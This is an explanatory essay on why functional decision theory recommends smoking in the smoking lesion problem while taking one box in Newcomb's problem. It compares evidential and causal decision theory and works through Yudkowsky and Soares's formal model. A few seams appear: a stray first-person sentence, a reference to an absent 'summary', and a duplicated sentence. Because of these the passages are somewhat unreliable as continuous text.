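# Functional decision theory's verdict to smoke in the smoking lesion problem

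## What is the smoking lesion problem, and how do the two older theories answer it?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In it, smoking is harmless, but smokers die of lung cancer far more often than other people because an inherited lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer. An agent who knows all this and would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

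Philosophers argue over the case because the main theories of rational choice disagree about it. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), at least in its simple form, refrains from smoking, while one who follows causal decision theory (CDT) smokes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT picks whichever output of her own decision-making rule would yield the best outcome, and she also smokes. This agreement with CDT is odd because FDT agrees with EDT instead on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predicted choices that many philosophers have taken to be the same problem as the smoking lesion.

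### The numbers

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop an invariably fatal lung cancer, as do 1% of people without it. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, however soon she dies, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The dollars are units of utility, which measure how much she values an outcome. There are four possible outcomes, since she may or may not smoke and may or may not get cancer.

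| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The lesion is a *common cause* of smoking and cancer, meaning that it produces both and so correlates them, though neither causes the other. In the same way, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Someone who learns that a stranger smokes should think the stranger more likely to get cancer, since smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among people without it.

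Smoking does cause lung cancer in the real world, and some writers doubt that readers can set that knowledge aside, as the story requires. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, avoids the smoking version for this reason, citing psychological research in which people who were given a logical syllogism often chose the common-sense conclusion instead of the one that followed. In his version, which uses chewing gum, a study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of everyone else. A second study finds that a gene explains the pattern. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum therefore protects people slightly in both groups, and it looks deadly in the overall figures only because carriers tend to chew it.

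Another replacement, the *toxoplasmosis dilemma*, uses a parasite that people can catch from cats. For the sake of the example, infection makes humans fonder of cats, an idea based on studies that may have failed to replicate. Subjects who pet a kitten have a 20% chance of latent infection, and those who don't have a 10% chance. Petting the kitten gives 1,000 units of pleasure, infection takes away 10,000,000, and this kitten cannot infect anyone. The decision has the same causal structure as the smoker's. A reader who would pet the kitten but feels that the agent should not smoke is probably reacting to what she knows about real cigarettes.

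### The evidential answer

EDT's rule is to choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. The agent scores each act by a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the weights are conditional probabilities, that is, the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act:

V(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | act) × u(outcome)

To use this she needs the probability of cancer given that she smokes, and the statement of the problem does not supply it. It supplies cancer rates for people with and without the lesion, and leaves open how closely smoking tracks the lesion. The simplest assumption, which Yudkowsky and Soares build into their formal model of the evidential agent, is that the act tracks the lesion perfectly: everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then smokers have a 99% chance of cancer, refrainers have a 1%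 chance, and the scores are

V(smoke) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

V(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Refraining comes out ahead by $979,000. The agent knows that putting the cigarette down will not remove a lesion or prevent a tumour. She refrains because people who refrain tend to fare better, and she would much rather learn that she is one of them.

Perfect tracking is a strong assumption, but the verdict barely needs it. Write s for the probability that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and r for the probability that she has it given that she refrains. With the cancer rates above, a little algebra gives

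V(refrain) − V(smoke) = $980,000 × (s − r) − $1,000

so refraining comes out ahead whenever s exceeds r by more than 1/980, roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose that 51% of smokers carry the lesion and 49% of refrainers do. The evidential agent still refrains, and by a margin of $18,600. With a life at stake against a small pleasure, almost any correlation will do.

EDT tells her not to smoke only if, when she chooses, her act would give her new evidence about the lesion. Defenders of EDT have attacked this assumption with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who notices her craving already has the evidence her act would give, so EDT lets her smoke. EDT also requires her to give each act a probability above zero, since she cannot condition on an event she is certain will not happen.

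### The causal answer

CDT's rule is to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The sum has the same form as before, and only the weights change. An early statement of the idea is Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972. He proposed to weight each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen", in place of the conditional probability:

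U(act) = sum over outcomes of P(if I did the act, the outcome would follow) × u(outcome)

He reasoned that an act can be evidence for a good or bad state of affairs without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for performing the act. An agent who chose on that basis would be changing the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts.

For the smoker, let c be the probability she now gives to getting cancer. Neither act causes cancer, so the same c goes into both lines:

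U(smoke) = (1 − c) × $1,001,000 + c × $1,000 = (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

U(refrain) = (1 − c) × $1,000,000

Smoking is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of c, so she does not need to know how common the lesion is.

The payoff table yields the same answer without any probabilities, because the top row beats the bottom row by $1,000 in each column. Decision theorists say that smoking *dominates* refraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who misuses this kind of reasoning. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. The argument fails because studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only where the state of the world does not depend on the act, and EDT and CDT disagree largely about what "depend" should mean. Causal theorists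 accept the dominance argument for smoking because cancer does not causally depend on it, while evidential theorists think the statistical link between the two is enough to block the argument.

### Newcomb's problem and the origin of the smoking case

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was that she would take only box B. The contents of box B can no longer change.

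An evidential agent takes one box. If she does, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent takes both boxes because she can't affect what is in box B, and box A adds $1,000 either way. Opinion is sharply divided on this problem, unlike on the medical one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% took both boxes and 31% took one.

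Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. The same paper contained an unnamed case built on an inherited condition. In a 1972 letter, a response to Nozick, Stalnaker described a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with the nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal in print in 1978, using kings instead of smokers. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the lesion version to Brian Skyrms in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms also presented a form of CDT that year that separates the factors an act may influence from those it may not. The idea predates all these papers, since the statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested in the 1950s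 that a shared genetic cause might explain the link between smoking and cancer. *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to evidential theories.

### One problem or two?

In Gibbard and Harper's best-known example, which Yudkowsky recounts, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic rulers often do such things and often lose their thrones to revolts, while charismatic rulers rarely do either. The revolts happen because of the uncharismatic rulers' sneaky and ignoble bearing, not because of their affairs. Solomon's bearing corresponds to the lesion, and Gibbard and Harper remarked in passing that Newcomb's paradox "has the same structure as the case of Solomon".

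Yudkowsky and Soares write down a full probability model of Newcomb's problem and turn it into a model of the smoking lesion problem by renaming its parts.

| In Newcomb's problem | In the smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| Predisposed to take one box | No lesion |
| Predisposed to take two boxes | Lesion |
| Predictor accurate (99%) | "Unlucky" (99%) |
| Predictor inaccurate (1%) | "Lucky" (1%) |
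| Prediction of one box | No cancer |
| Prediction of two boxes | Cancer |
| Box B full | Alive |
| Box B empty | Dead |
| Takes only box B | Refrains |
| Takes both boxes | Smokes |

Take an agent with a two-boxing predisposition who meets an accurate predictor. The predictor forecasts two boxes, and box B is empty. After the renaming, an agent with the lesion is unlucky, develops cancer and dies. Every probability and every payoff carries over. (The labels for luck suit only people who have the lesion. Someone without it who gets the 1-in-100 "lucky" draw is the one who falls ill.)

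EDT uses only the agent's probabilities and utilities. These are the same in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, so an evidential agent must treat the two alike, and she takes one box and refrains from smoking. CDT also uses information about what causes what, but this is the same in both problems too. In each, something the agent's act cannot affect has fixed whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she chooses only whether to accept a sure $1,000. A causal agent accepts it both times, so she takes two boxes and smokes. Gibbard and Harper concluded that these are the only consistent combinations. An agent who took one box and smoked would be treating a correlation as a reason in one problem and dismissing the same correlation in the other.

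Causal theorists argue for two-boxing by appealing to medical Newcomb problems, in which a bodily condition, rather than a predictor, makes an act correlate with a bad outcome. These cases matter to the debate largely because people seem surer of their answers there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls them the most famous of the realistic cases that some authors have offered for this purpose. Causal theorists argue that giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion is plainly irrational, and that one-boxing is the same mistake. If one-boxers end up rich, they say, that is because the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

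The argument works only if the two cases match in every respect relevant to rational choice. The renaming shows that they match in their probabilities, payoffs and causal structure, but it cannot show that nothing else is relevant. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, recognised this problem in 1969. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he challenged one-boxers to say what difference between the cases justified following dominance in one and abandoning it in the other. He also warned his fellow two-boxers not to declare victory if one-boxers had no answer. People do find the medical case clearer than Newcomb's, and a two-boxer who thinks the cases are identical needs to explain why.

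Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent who takes one box and smokes to get the highest average utility. They reject Gibbard and Harper's view that this combination is inconsistent, arguing that a prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that a lesion does not.

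## Why does functional decision theory smoke here but take one box from a predictor?

The smoker chooses by a procedure that takes in her beliefs and desires and returns an act. FDT treats this procedure as a fixed mathematical function, her *decision function*, and has her choose its output. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain that an FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which of her physical actions would.

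The new wording matters only if something besides her own act depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction does. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent reasons, so the prediction very probably already matches whatever the agent concludes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A thing subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different if the function's output were different, whether or not a causal signal links them.

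### Calculators that must agree

The main illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be nearly certain that the other shows it too, although neither machine affects the other. The match isn't guaranteed, because a cosmic ray might cause an error in one of them, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time likewise matches the agent's choice imperfectly.

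Now suppose that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other. But if a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. Yudkowsky and Soares also count this as subjunctive dependence, because she would have written something else if the sum had come out differently. An FDT agent therefore considers all the usual effects of her acts. If smoking did cause cancer, she would weigh that just as an agent following causal decision theory would.

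The pink calculators are a loose analogy for the lesion, since the lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while the calculators are the same colour by coincidence. But a common cause would not change the point, because even if one factory had painted both calculators pink, repainting the one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The matching sums also have a common cause, whoever built the machines, but an example from Yudkowsky shows that this doesn't fully explain the match. One factory makes two calculators and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune, where both are set to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168 but hasn't worked out which. She inspects both machines completely and finds them in perfect order. If their physical history were all that connected them, she could now learn nothing about one screen by looking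 at the other. But she still expects the screens to match. She gives each answer a 50% chance on each screen, yet she would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. She can learn about one screen from the other because both machines perform the calculation whose result she doesn't know.

The lesion works differently. Once an observer knows whether someone has it, learning that the person smokes tells her nothing more about cancer.

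### The two pairs of hypotheticals

An FDT agent compares her options by considering, for each one, how the world would be if her decision function returned that option. In each of these *hypotheticals*, she changes the function's output and everything that subjunctively depends on it, and leaves the rest alone.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes along with the choice she pictures making. Box B is 99% likely to be full if she takes only that box, and 99% likely to be empty if she takes both. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same values an evidential agent gets, so she takes one box.

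In the smoking lesion problem her act is the only thing that changes. Write p for her probability of getting cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares have her compare "I smoke (and have probability p of cancer)" with refraining at the same p. The sums are then the causal agent's, and smoking wins by $1,000 whatever p is. If she thinks it an even chance that she has the lesion, for instance, p is 50% and the values are $501,000 and $500,000. (The lesion also changes what she enjoys, and her desires feed into her decision function, a complication that the formal model has to deal with.)

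An agent who follows functional decision theory can smoke without ignoring the evidence that smokers get cancer more often. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a hypothetical as a tool for choosing, like notes on scratch paper, and not as a belief. Once she has decided to smoke, she may well have to conclude that she probably has the lesion, and she can be as worried about that as anyone else. She just doesn't think that deciding to refrain would have made her healthier.

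One of these two hypotheticals is impossible, because a function that returns "smoke" for a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 has to be 7336. The agent still has to work out what else would be true in it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They hope the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory.

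Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a false mathematical claim. If the agent reasons that way, then supposing she takes both boxes implies that box B is both full and empty. Likewise, supposing the smoker refrains implies both that she gets cancer and that she doesn't. So when Yudkowsky and Soares write the same p into both hypotheticals, they rely on a judgement, which most readers will share, that a lesion doesn't track the output of a calculation. They don't derive the p from a worked-out theory of impossible suppositions.

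### The same act as a causal agent, for a different reason

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares the theories by asking which correlations they count besides those the act itself causes. CDT counts none of these, and EDT counts all of them. FDT counts only those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and otherwise works like CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, the only correlation that the act doesn't cause runs through the lesion, which would be the same whatever the algorithm's output. FDT therefore ignores it and makes the same calculation as CDT.

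Causal decision theory and FDT choose differently if a predictor replaces the lesion. Suppose that, years ago, a scientist modelled the smoker's reasoning, forecast whether she would smoke, and gave her a slow cancer if and only if the forecast was that she would. The scientist is right 99% of the time. Nothing the smoker does now can change whether she has the cancer, so a causal agent still smokes. An FDT agent refrains, because by FDT's calculation smoking has an expected value of $11,000 and refraining $990,000. This is Newcomb's problem with cancer in place of money. An FDT agent smokes in the original problem because nothing that determines whether she gets cancer involves predicting her choice. The predictor case shows that her reason for smoking is never that it is too late to do anything about the cancer.

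A causal agent imagines changing only this one act, while an FDT agent imagines changing what her decision function returns wherever anyone computes it. As Schwarz describes it, she asks what would happen if FDT recommended smoking. Every FDT agent in her situation would then smoke, but this would not change who has the lesion.

Most people already agree that the smoker should smoke. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the smoking lesion as a teaching example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial. FDT's agreement with CDT about smoking is therefore fairly weak evidence for FDT. Its defenders have to justify the claim that the combination of smoking and one-boxing is right.

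### Chewing gum and timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had reached the same verdict in 2010 about his chewing-gum case, in which gum protects people against throat abscesses but carriers of a dangerous gene tend to chew it. He used *timeless decision theory*, an earlier theory that also has the agent choose the output of an abstract computation.

Yudkowsky first asks how chewing gum could remain a sign of the gene. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would start chewing gum as soon as the second study appeared, and chewing would no longer indicate who had the gene. To preserve the correlation, he invents a population in which non-carriers are evidential agents, who avoid gum because avoiding it is good news. The gene turns carriers into a different kind of decision-maker, and they chew. A man called Louie, who may not know which kind he is, has to choose whether to chew.

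The gene determines which of two computations a person's brain runs, but it doesn't affect what either computation returns, just as a calculator factory doesn't affect what 678 × 987 equals. If the carriers' computation returned "avoid gum", they would still be carriers, and 99% of them would die of abscesses instead of 89%. If the non-carriers' computation returned "chew gum", their death rate would fall from 11% to 8%. Chewing is therefore better for Louie whether or not he carries the gene.

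An evidential agent may think that if she avoided gum, she would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky argues that a carrier who thinks this way imagines her own computation returning "avoid" while the same computation returns "chew" in every other carrier. That is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. If the carriers' computation returned "avoid", the whole population would avoid gum, and avoiding it would no longer be evidence about who has the gene.

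I find no such step in the bare statement that p is the same in both hypotheticals.

The gum argument explains why the correlation would not follow a change in the output, whereas the 2017 discussion of smoking mostly appeals to the reader's sense that a lesion is not a predictor. But the argument needs a gene that changes how people decide, which is stranger than a lesion that makes them love smoking. It also doesn't reassure Louie, since Yudkowsky accepts that if Louie decides to chew, he should conclude that he probably has the gene.

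### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky also argues that a predictor differs from a gene or a lesion even by a causal agent's standards. Suppose a causal agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined her, and she can make an unbreakable resolution. If she does nothing, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If she resolves to take one box, the predictor will very probably foresee it and fill box B, so she can expect $990,000. Her resolution would cause the money to be in box B, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the chance to make it.

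She is then offered a binding promise not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads. She turns it down even if it is free, because she would lose the $1,000 pleasure and her health would not improve. Yudkowsky and Soares, who restate the argument in 2017, cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for the point that she would accept the first offer and refuse the second. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision.

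The comparison is not quite even, because the promise about boxes comes before the prediction, whereas the promise about smoking comes when the lesion is already there. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, *Newcomb's Soda*, removes this difference in timing. Subjects in a trial will each drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Those who get the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000 after the trial, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

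Here an agent can commit to a flavor before she drinks the soda, but a causal agent still sees no reason to commit to chocolate, since her commitment doesn't affect which soda she gets. Even an evidential agent would rather commit to vanilla at this stage, for an expected $501,000 against $500,000. She changes her mind after drinking the soda, because her choice is then evidence of which soda she drank, and chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla. The evidential agent therefore abandons her own best plan in the soda problem, as the causal agent does in Newcomb's problem.

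In both problems, an FDT agent does what she would have bound herself to do. She takes one box and eats vanilla, the counterpart of smoking. Since a single policy produces both choices, this goes some way towards answering Gibbard and Harper's charge that the combination is inconsistent. Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. The sample is too small to prove much, but the combination evidently comes naturally to some people.

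### What a two-boxer can accept

A two-boxer can grant all of this and still take both boxes, arguing that a resolution made before the prediction affects the money in the boxes and a later choice does not. Yudkowsky expects causal theorists to protest that people who commit early cause the good outcome, while people who choose one box later merely receive it. He claims to have shown that the problems have different structures, and at this stage he does not press the case against CDT further.

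Recent defences of two-boxing build the distinction into the problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that the agent must have ample time to think after the boxes are full, because thinking before then might causally influence the prediction. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that an agent should bind herself to one box if she can do so in time. But he holds that an agent who has done this no longer decides anything at the boxes. In his view, she carries out a plan like an automaton, and this does not show that one-boxing would be rational for someone still free to choose. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, makes the related point that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

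Yudkowsky and Soares object that a causal agent who follows this advice will want to stop being a causal agent before her next Newcomb problem. They think that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Some causal theorists, including Burgess, accept the inconsistency over time and do not think it irrational. Others have argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when the agent cannot bind herself. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The dispute is over whether belonging to a good policy makes an act rational. Two-boxers deny that it does, so the precommitment argument doesn't settle the dispute.

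Schwarz also doubts that being a one-boxer is a good policy in general. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. An agent who doesn't know which problem is more likely can't tell which disposition will earn more.

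Neal thinks that a causal agent should sometimes take one box. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and on some views of consciousness the simulation would have experiences just like hers. She could not then tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, taking one box would cause the predictor to fill it. The smoker has no such doubt, because a lesion does not contain a copy of her. On this view, a causal agent can treat the lesion differently from at least one kind of predictor without appealing to subjunctive dependence.

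None of these disagreements affects whether the agent should smoke. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs (2023)* divides acting as one would have precommitted into two steps. The agent selects a decision rule instead of a single decision, and she stops conditioning on what she has observed. The smoker cannot observe her lesion, so the second step changes nothing for her, and the best rule she could select is to smoke. She would have made the same plan beforehand, and a two-boxer who thinks such plans are irrelevant would also smoke.

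## How does the calculation go when the lesion changes what the agent wants?

The informal argument for smoking compares two hypotheticals and assigns the same probability of cancer to both. It ignores that the lesion makes people love smoking. A lesion that changes what an agent wants will often change what she decides, so FDT may no longer be able to set the lesion aside. Yudkowsky and Soares address this with a formal model in which agents with and without the lesion want different things. The agent with the lesion still smokes in this model, but the advantage of smoking is smaller than in the informal calculation.

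### Graphs and interventions

The model is built on a *dependence graph*, a diagram in which an arrow runs from A to B if changing A would change B. Sjölander draws a simple one for the smoking lesion. Arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from smoking and cancer to utility. (Sjölander adds an arrow from smoking to cancer, for versions of the story in which smoking does harm. It has no place here.)

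An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and updates only what lies downstream of it. It is usually written with Judea Pearl's "do" notation. To work out do(smoking = no), the agent sets smoking to "no", follows the arrow to utility, and subtracts the $1,000 that smoking would have brought her. No arrow leads from smoking to the lesion or to cancer, so their probabilities stay the same. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the operation amounts to cutting the arrow into the decision, so that the decision no longer provides information about whatever used to influence it.

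Conditioning leaves the arrow in place. An agent who conditions on having refrained reasons back along it to the lesion, and from there down to cancer. The three theories can then be written as three ways of scoring an act a, where V is the agent's utility and E(V | ...) is its expected value:

EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

In each case the agent performs the act with the highest score. Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule for FDT as their equation (4):

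FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities, G is her graph, and x is what she has observed. The smoker observes nothing that bears on her choice, so we can omit x.

FDT appears on the left side of the equation as the act she performs, and on the right as a variable in her model of the world. The variable stands for the output of her decision function when the inputs are P and G. She can manipulate it without knowing its value, much as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up. Her model has to contain a description of itself, but a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build such a model, so the circularity is harmless.

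Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical statement and works out what else would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so equation (4) takes the graph as given. They therefore assume, before the calculation starts, that no arrow runs from the agent's output to cancer.

### Two sets of desires

The lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares represent this with two utility functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it. Not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000 to either. Fiona, their name for the agent who follows equation (4), has one of these utility functions but can't tell which.

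In their model the utility function is part of what Fiona feeds into her decision function. Two utility functions therefore make two possible inputs, and there is an output for each. Write FDT(S) for the output when the smoker's utilities go in, and FDT(R) for the output when the non-smoker's utilities go in. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of two decision functions that she might be running, though both are the same algorithm with different desires plugged into it. The graph has a variable for each, and a rule for which of them controls what she does:

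If Fiona has the lesion, her act is FDT(S).

If Fiona does not have the lesion, her act is FDT(R).

Three arrows lead into Fiona's act, one from the lesion and one from each of the two outputs, FDT(S) and FDT(R). Of these three, only the lesion also has an arrow to cancer. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, however, an arrow runs from her decision function to the prediction. This is why the renaming that turns Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion works for evidential and causal agents but fails for Fiona, who has to draw a new graph.

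### The sum for an agent with the lesion

Suppose that Fiona does have the lesion. Equation (4) then has her intervene on FDT(S), and she needs two probabilities to do the sum.

The agent needs two probabilities. The first, p, is her probability that she has the lesion, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. (In the informal argument, p was her probability of cancer. That probability is now 1% plus 98% of p.) The second, q, is her probability that FDT(R) is "smoke", meaning that she would smoke if she had the non-smoker's desires. She needs no probability for FDT(S), because the intervention sets its value.

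She first supposes that FDT(S) is "smoke". If she has the lesion, she has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which is worth $10,000. Her act is FDT(S), so she smokes and gains another $1,000. If she doesn't have the lesion, she has a 99% chance of avoiding cancer, worth $990,000. Her act is then FDT(R), so she smokes with probability q, and this adds q × $1,000. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

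EU(smoke) = p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q$1,000)

Now she supposes that FDT(S) is "refrain". If she has the lesion, she loses the $1,000 from smoking and nothing else changes. If she doesn't have it, nothing changes at all, because FDT(S) isn't what controls her act:

EU(refrain) = p($10,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q$1,000)

Smoking comes out ahead by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

In the informal argument, smoking won by the full $1,000. The margin is smaller here because Fiona's output makes a difference only if she has the lesion, to which she assigns probability p. If p is 50% and q is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000. If p is 1%, the values are $980,210 and $980,200. The margin shrinks as p falls, but it never becomes negative.

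The large sums cancel because p is the same in both lines. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as an identity in which her probability of having the lesion is p before any intervention, when she sets FDT(S) to "smoke", and when she sets it to "refrain". An evidential calculation on the same model would instead condition on smoking. If q is 0, only people with the lesion smoke, so conditioning on smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion to 1.

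The value of q doesn't matter either, because the same term appears in both lines. So it makes no difference how unsure Fiona is about what she would do if she had other desires.

### The sum for an agent without the lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the correct value of q is 0 and leave the reader to check it. To do so, suppose that Fiona does not have the lesion. She now intervenes on FDT(R), and she values smoking at −$1. Let k be her probability that FDT(S) is "smoke". Then

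EU(smoke) = p($10,000 − k$1) + (1 − p)($990,000 − $1)

EU(refrain) = p($10,000 − k$1) + (1 − p)($990,000)

Refraining is worth (1 − p) × $1 more than smoking, so she refrains. FDT(R) is therefore "refrain" and q is indeed 0, while k is 1 by the earlier sum. Each version of Fiona can reason about the other without a regress, because q drops out of one comparison and k out of the other.

Agents who follow FDT therefore smoke if they have the lesion and refrain if they don't. A population of such agents would show the correlation that the story requires. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, the correlation arose only because carriers and non-carriers of the gene followed different decision theories. Here everyone follows the same theory, and the correlation comes from the difference in their desires.

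### Desire is an input

The lesion affects both what the agent wants and what her decision function outputs. Levinstein and Soares list the agent's utility function among the inputs to her algorithm, along with her probabilities and her observations. The lesion changes that input, and the output changes with it, from "refrain" to "smoke". If the output didn't change, FDT agents with the lesion would smoke no more often than anyone else.

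The summary probably garbles a true claim, that a lesion can't change what an algorithm returns *for a given input*. Levinstein and Soares make this point about another puzzle, in which a lesion affects people's readiness to shoot a despot. The probabilities, graph and utilities fix the output, so they conclude that no arrow can run from the lesion to it. Likewise, FDT(S) would be "smoke" even if nobody had ever had the lesion. Like the gene in the chewing-gum case, the lesion determines only which of two fixed answers controls what Fiona does.

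However, the verdict requires only that cancer not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. Intervening on a variable removes the arrows into it and keeps the arrows out of it. Smoking would therefore still be the better choice however strongly the lesion influenced her decision, as long as no arrow led from the decision to the cancer.

If a scientist gives cancer to predicted smokers, FDT tells people to refrain, even though he has no influence on what they want or on what their decision functions return. A lack of such influence is therefore not enough for FDT to recommend smoking. FDT recommends it in the lesion problem because, as Yudkowsky and Soares write when explaining why Fiona needs a new graph, whether the cancer spreads "does not depend upon the output of the FDT procedure".

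### How can she use desires she doesn't know about?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona's desires are a black box to her, which still seems at odds with their model. If she has the lesion, then under equation (4) she correctly intervenes on FDT(S) and correctly counts smoking as worth $1,000. If she could see herself doing this, she would know that she had the lesion.

We can solve this problem by distinguishing the inputs to her calculation from her beliefs. Equation (4) runs on whatever inputs she has, so if she has the smoker's utilities, it uses those, and she doesn't have to identify them beforehand.

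*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online essay about evidential and causal agents, describes an agent with two modules. One holds its beliefs about the world, and the other combines those beliefs with its utility function to score the available acts. The belief module has no record of the utility function and cannot observe the scoring, so the agent acts on its desires but can learn what they are only by seeing what it does. The essay calls this "simply a bad agent design", but adds that it may not be a bad model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values.

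Whether anyone could really be so ignorant matters a lot to EDT's answer but little to Fiona's, because finding out whether she has the lesion wouldn't change what she does. If she learns that she has it, p becomes 1 and smoking is better by the full $1,000. If she learns that she doesn't, p becomes 0 and refraining is better by $1.

The oddity can matter, though, when the payoffs are different. In the essay, there are equal numbers of robots that love smoking and robots that don't, and a hunter destroys every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes. A reply to the essay changes the payoffs. The robots no longer care about being destroyed, but a smoke-lover that smokes later becomes terribly ill. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter arrives before the illness and −90 if the hunter never comes, while not smoking is worth 0.

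A smoke-lover that follows CDT and doesn't know which kind of robot it is gives itself an even chance of being destroyed. It therefore scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. But the hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, so this robot would have gained 10 by smoking.

The reply does not cover FDT, but the payoffs fit easily into Yudkowsky and Soares's graph. A smoke-lover's output controls the robot's act only if the robot is a smoke-lover, and in that case the hunter is certain to destroy it. Smoking is therefore better by 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the robot smokes. So CDT and FDT can disagree about a lesion-like case that contains no predictor.

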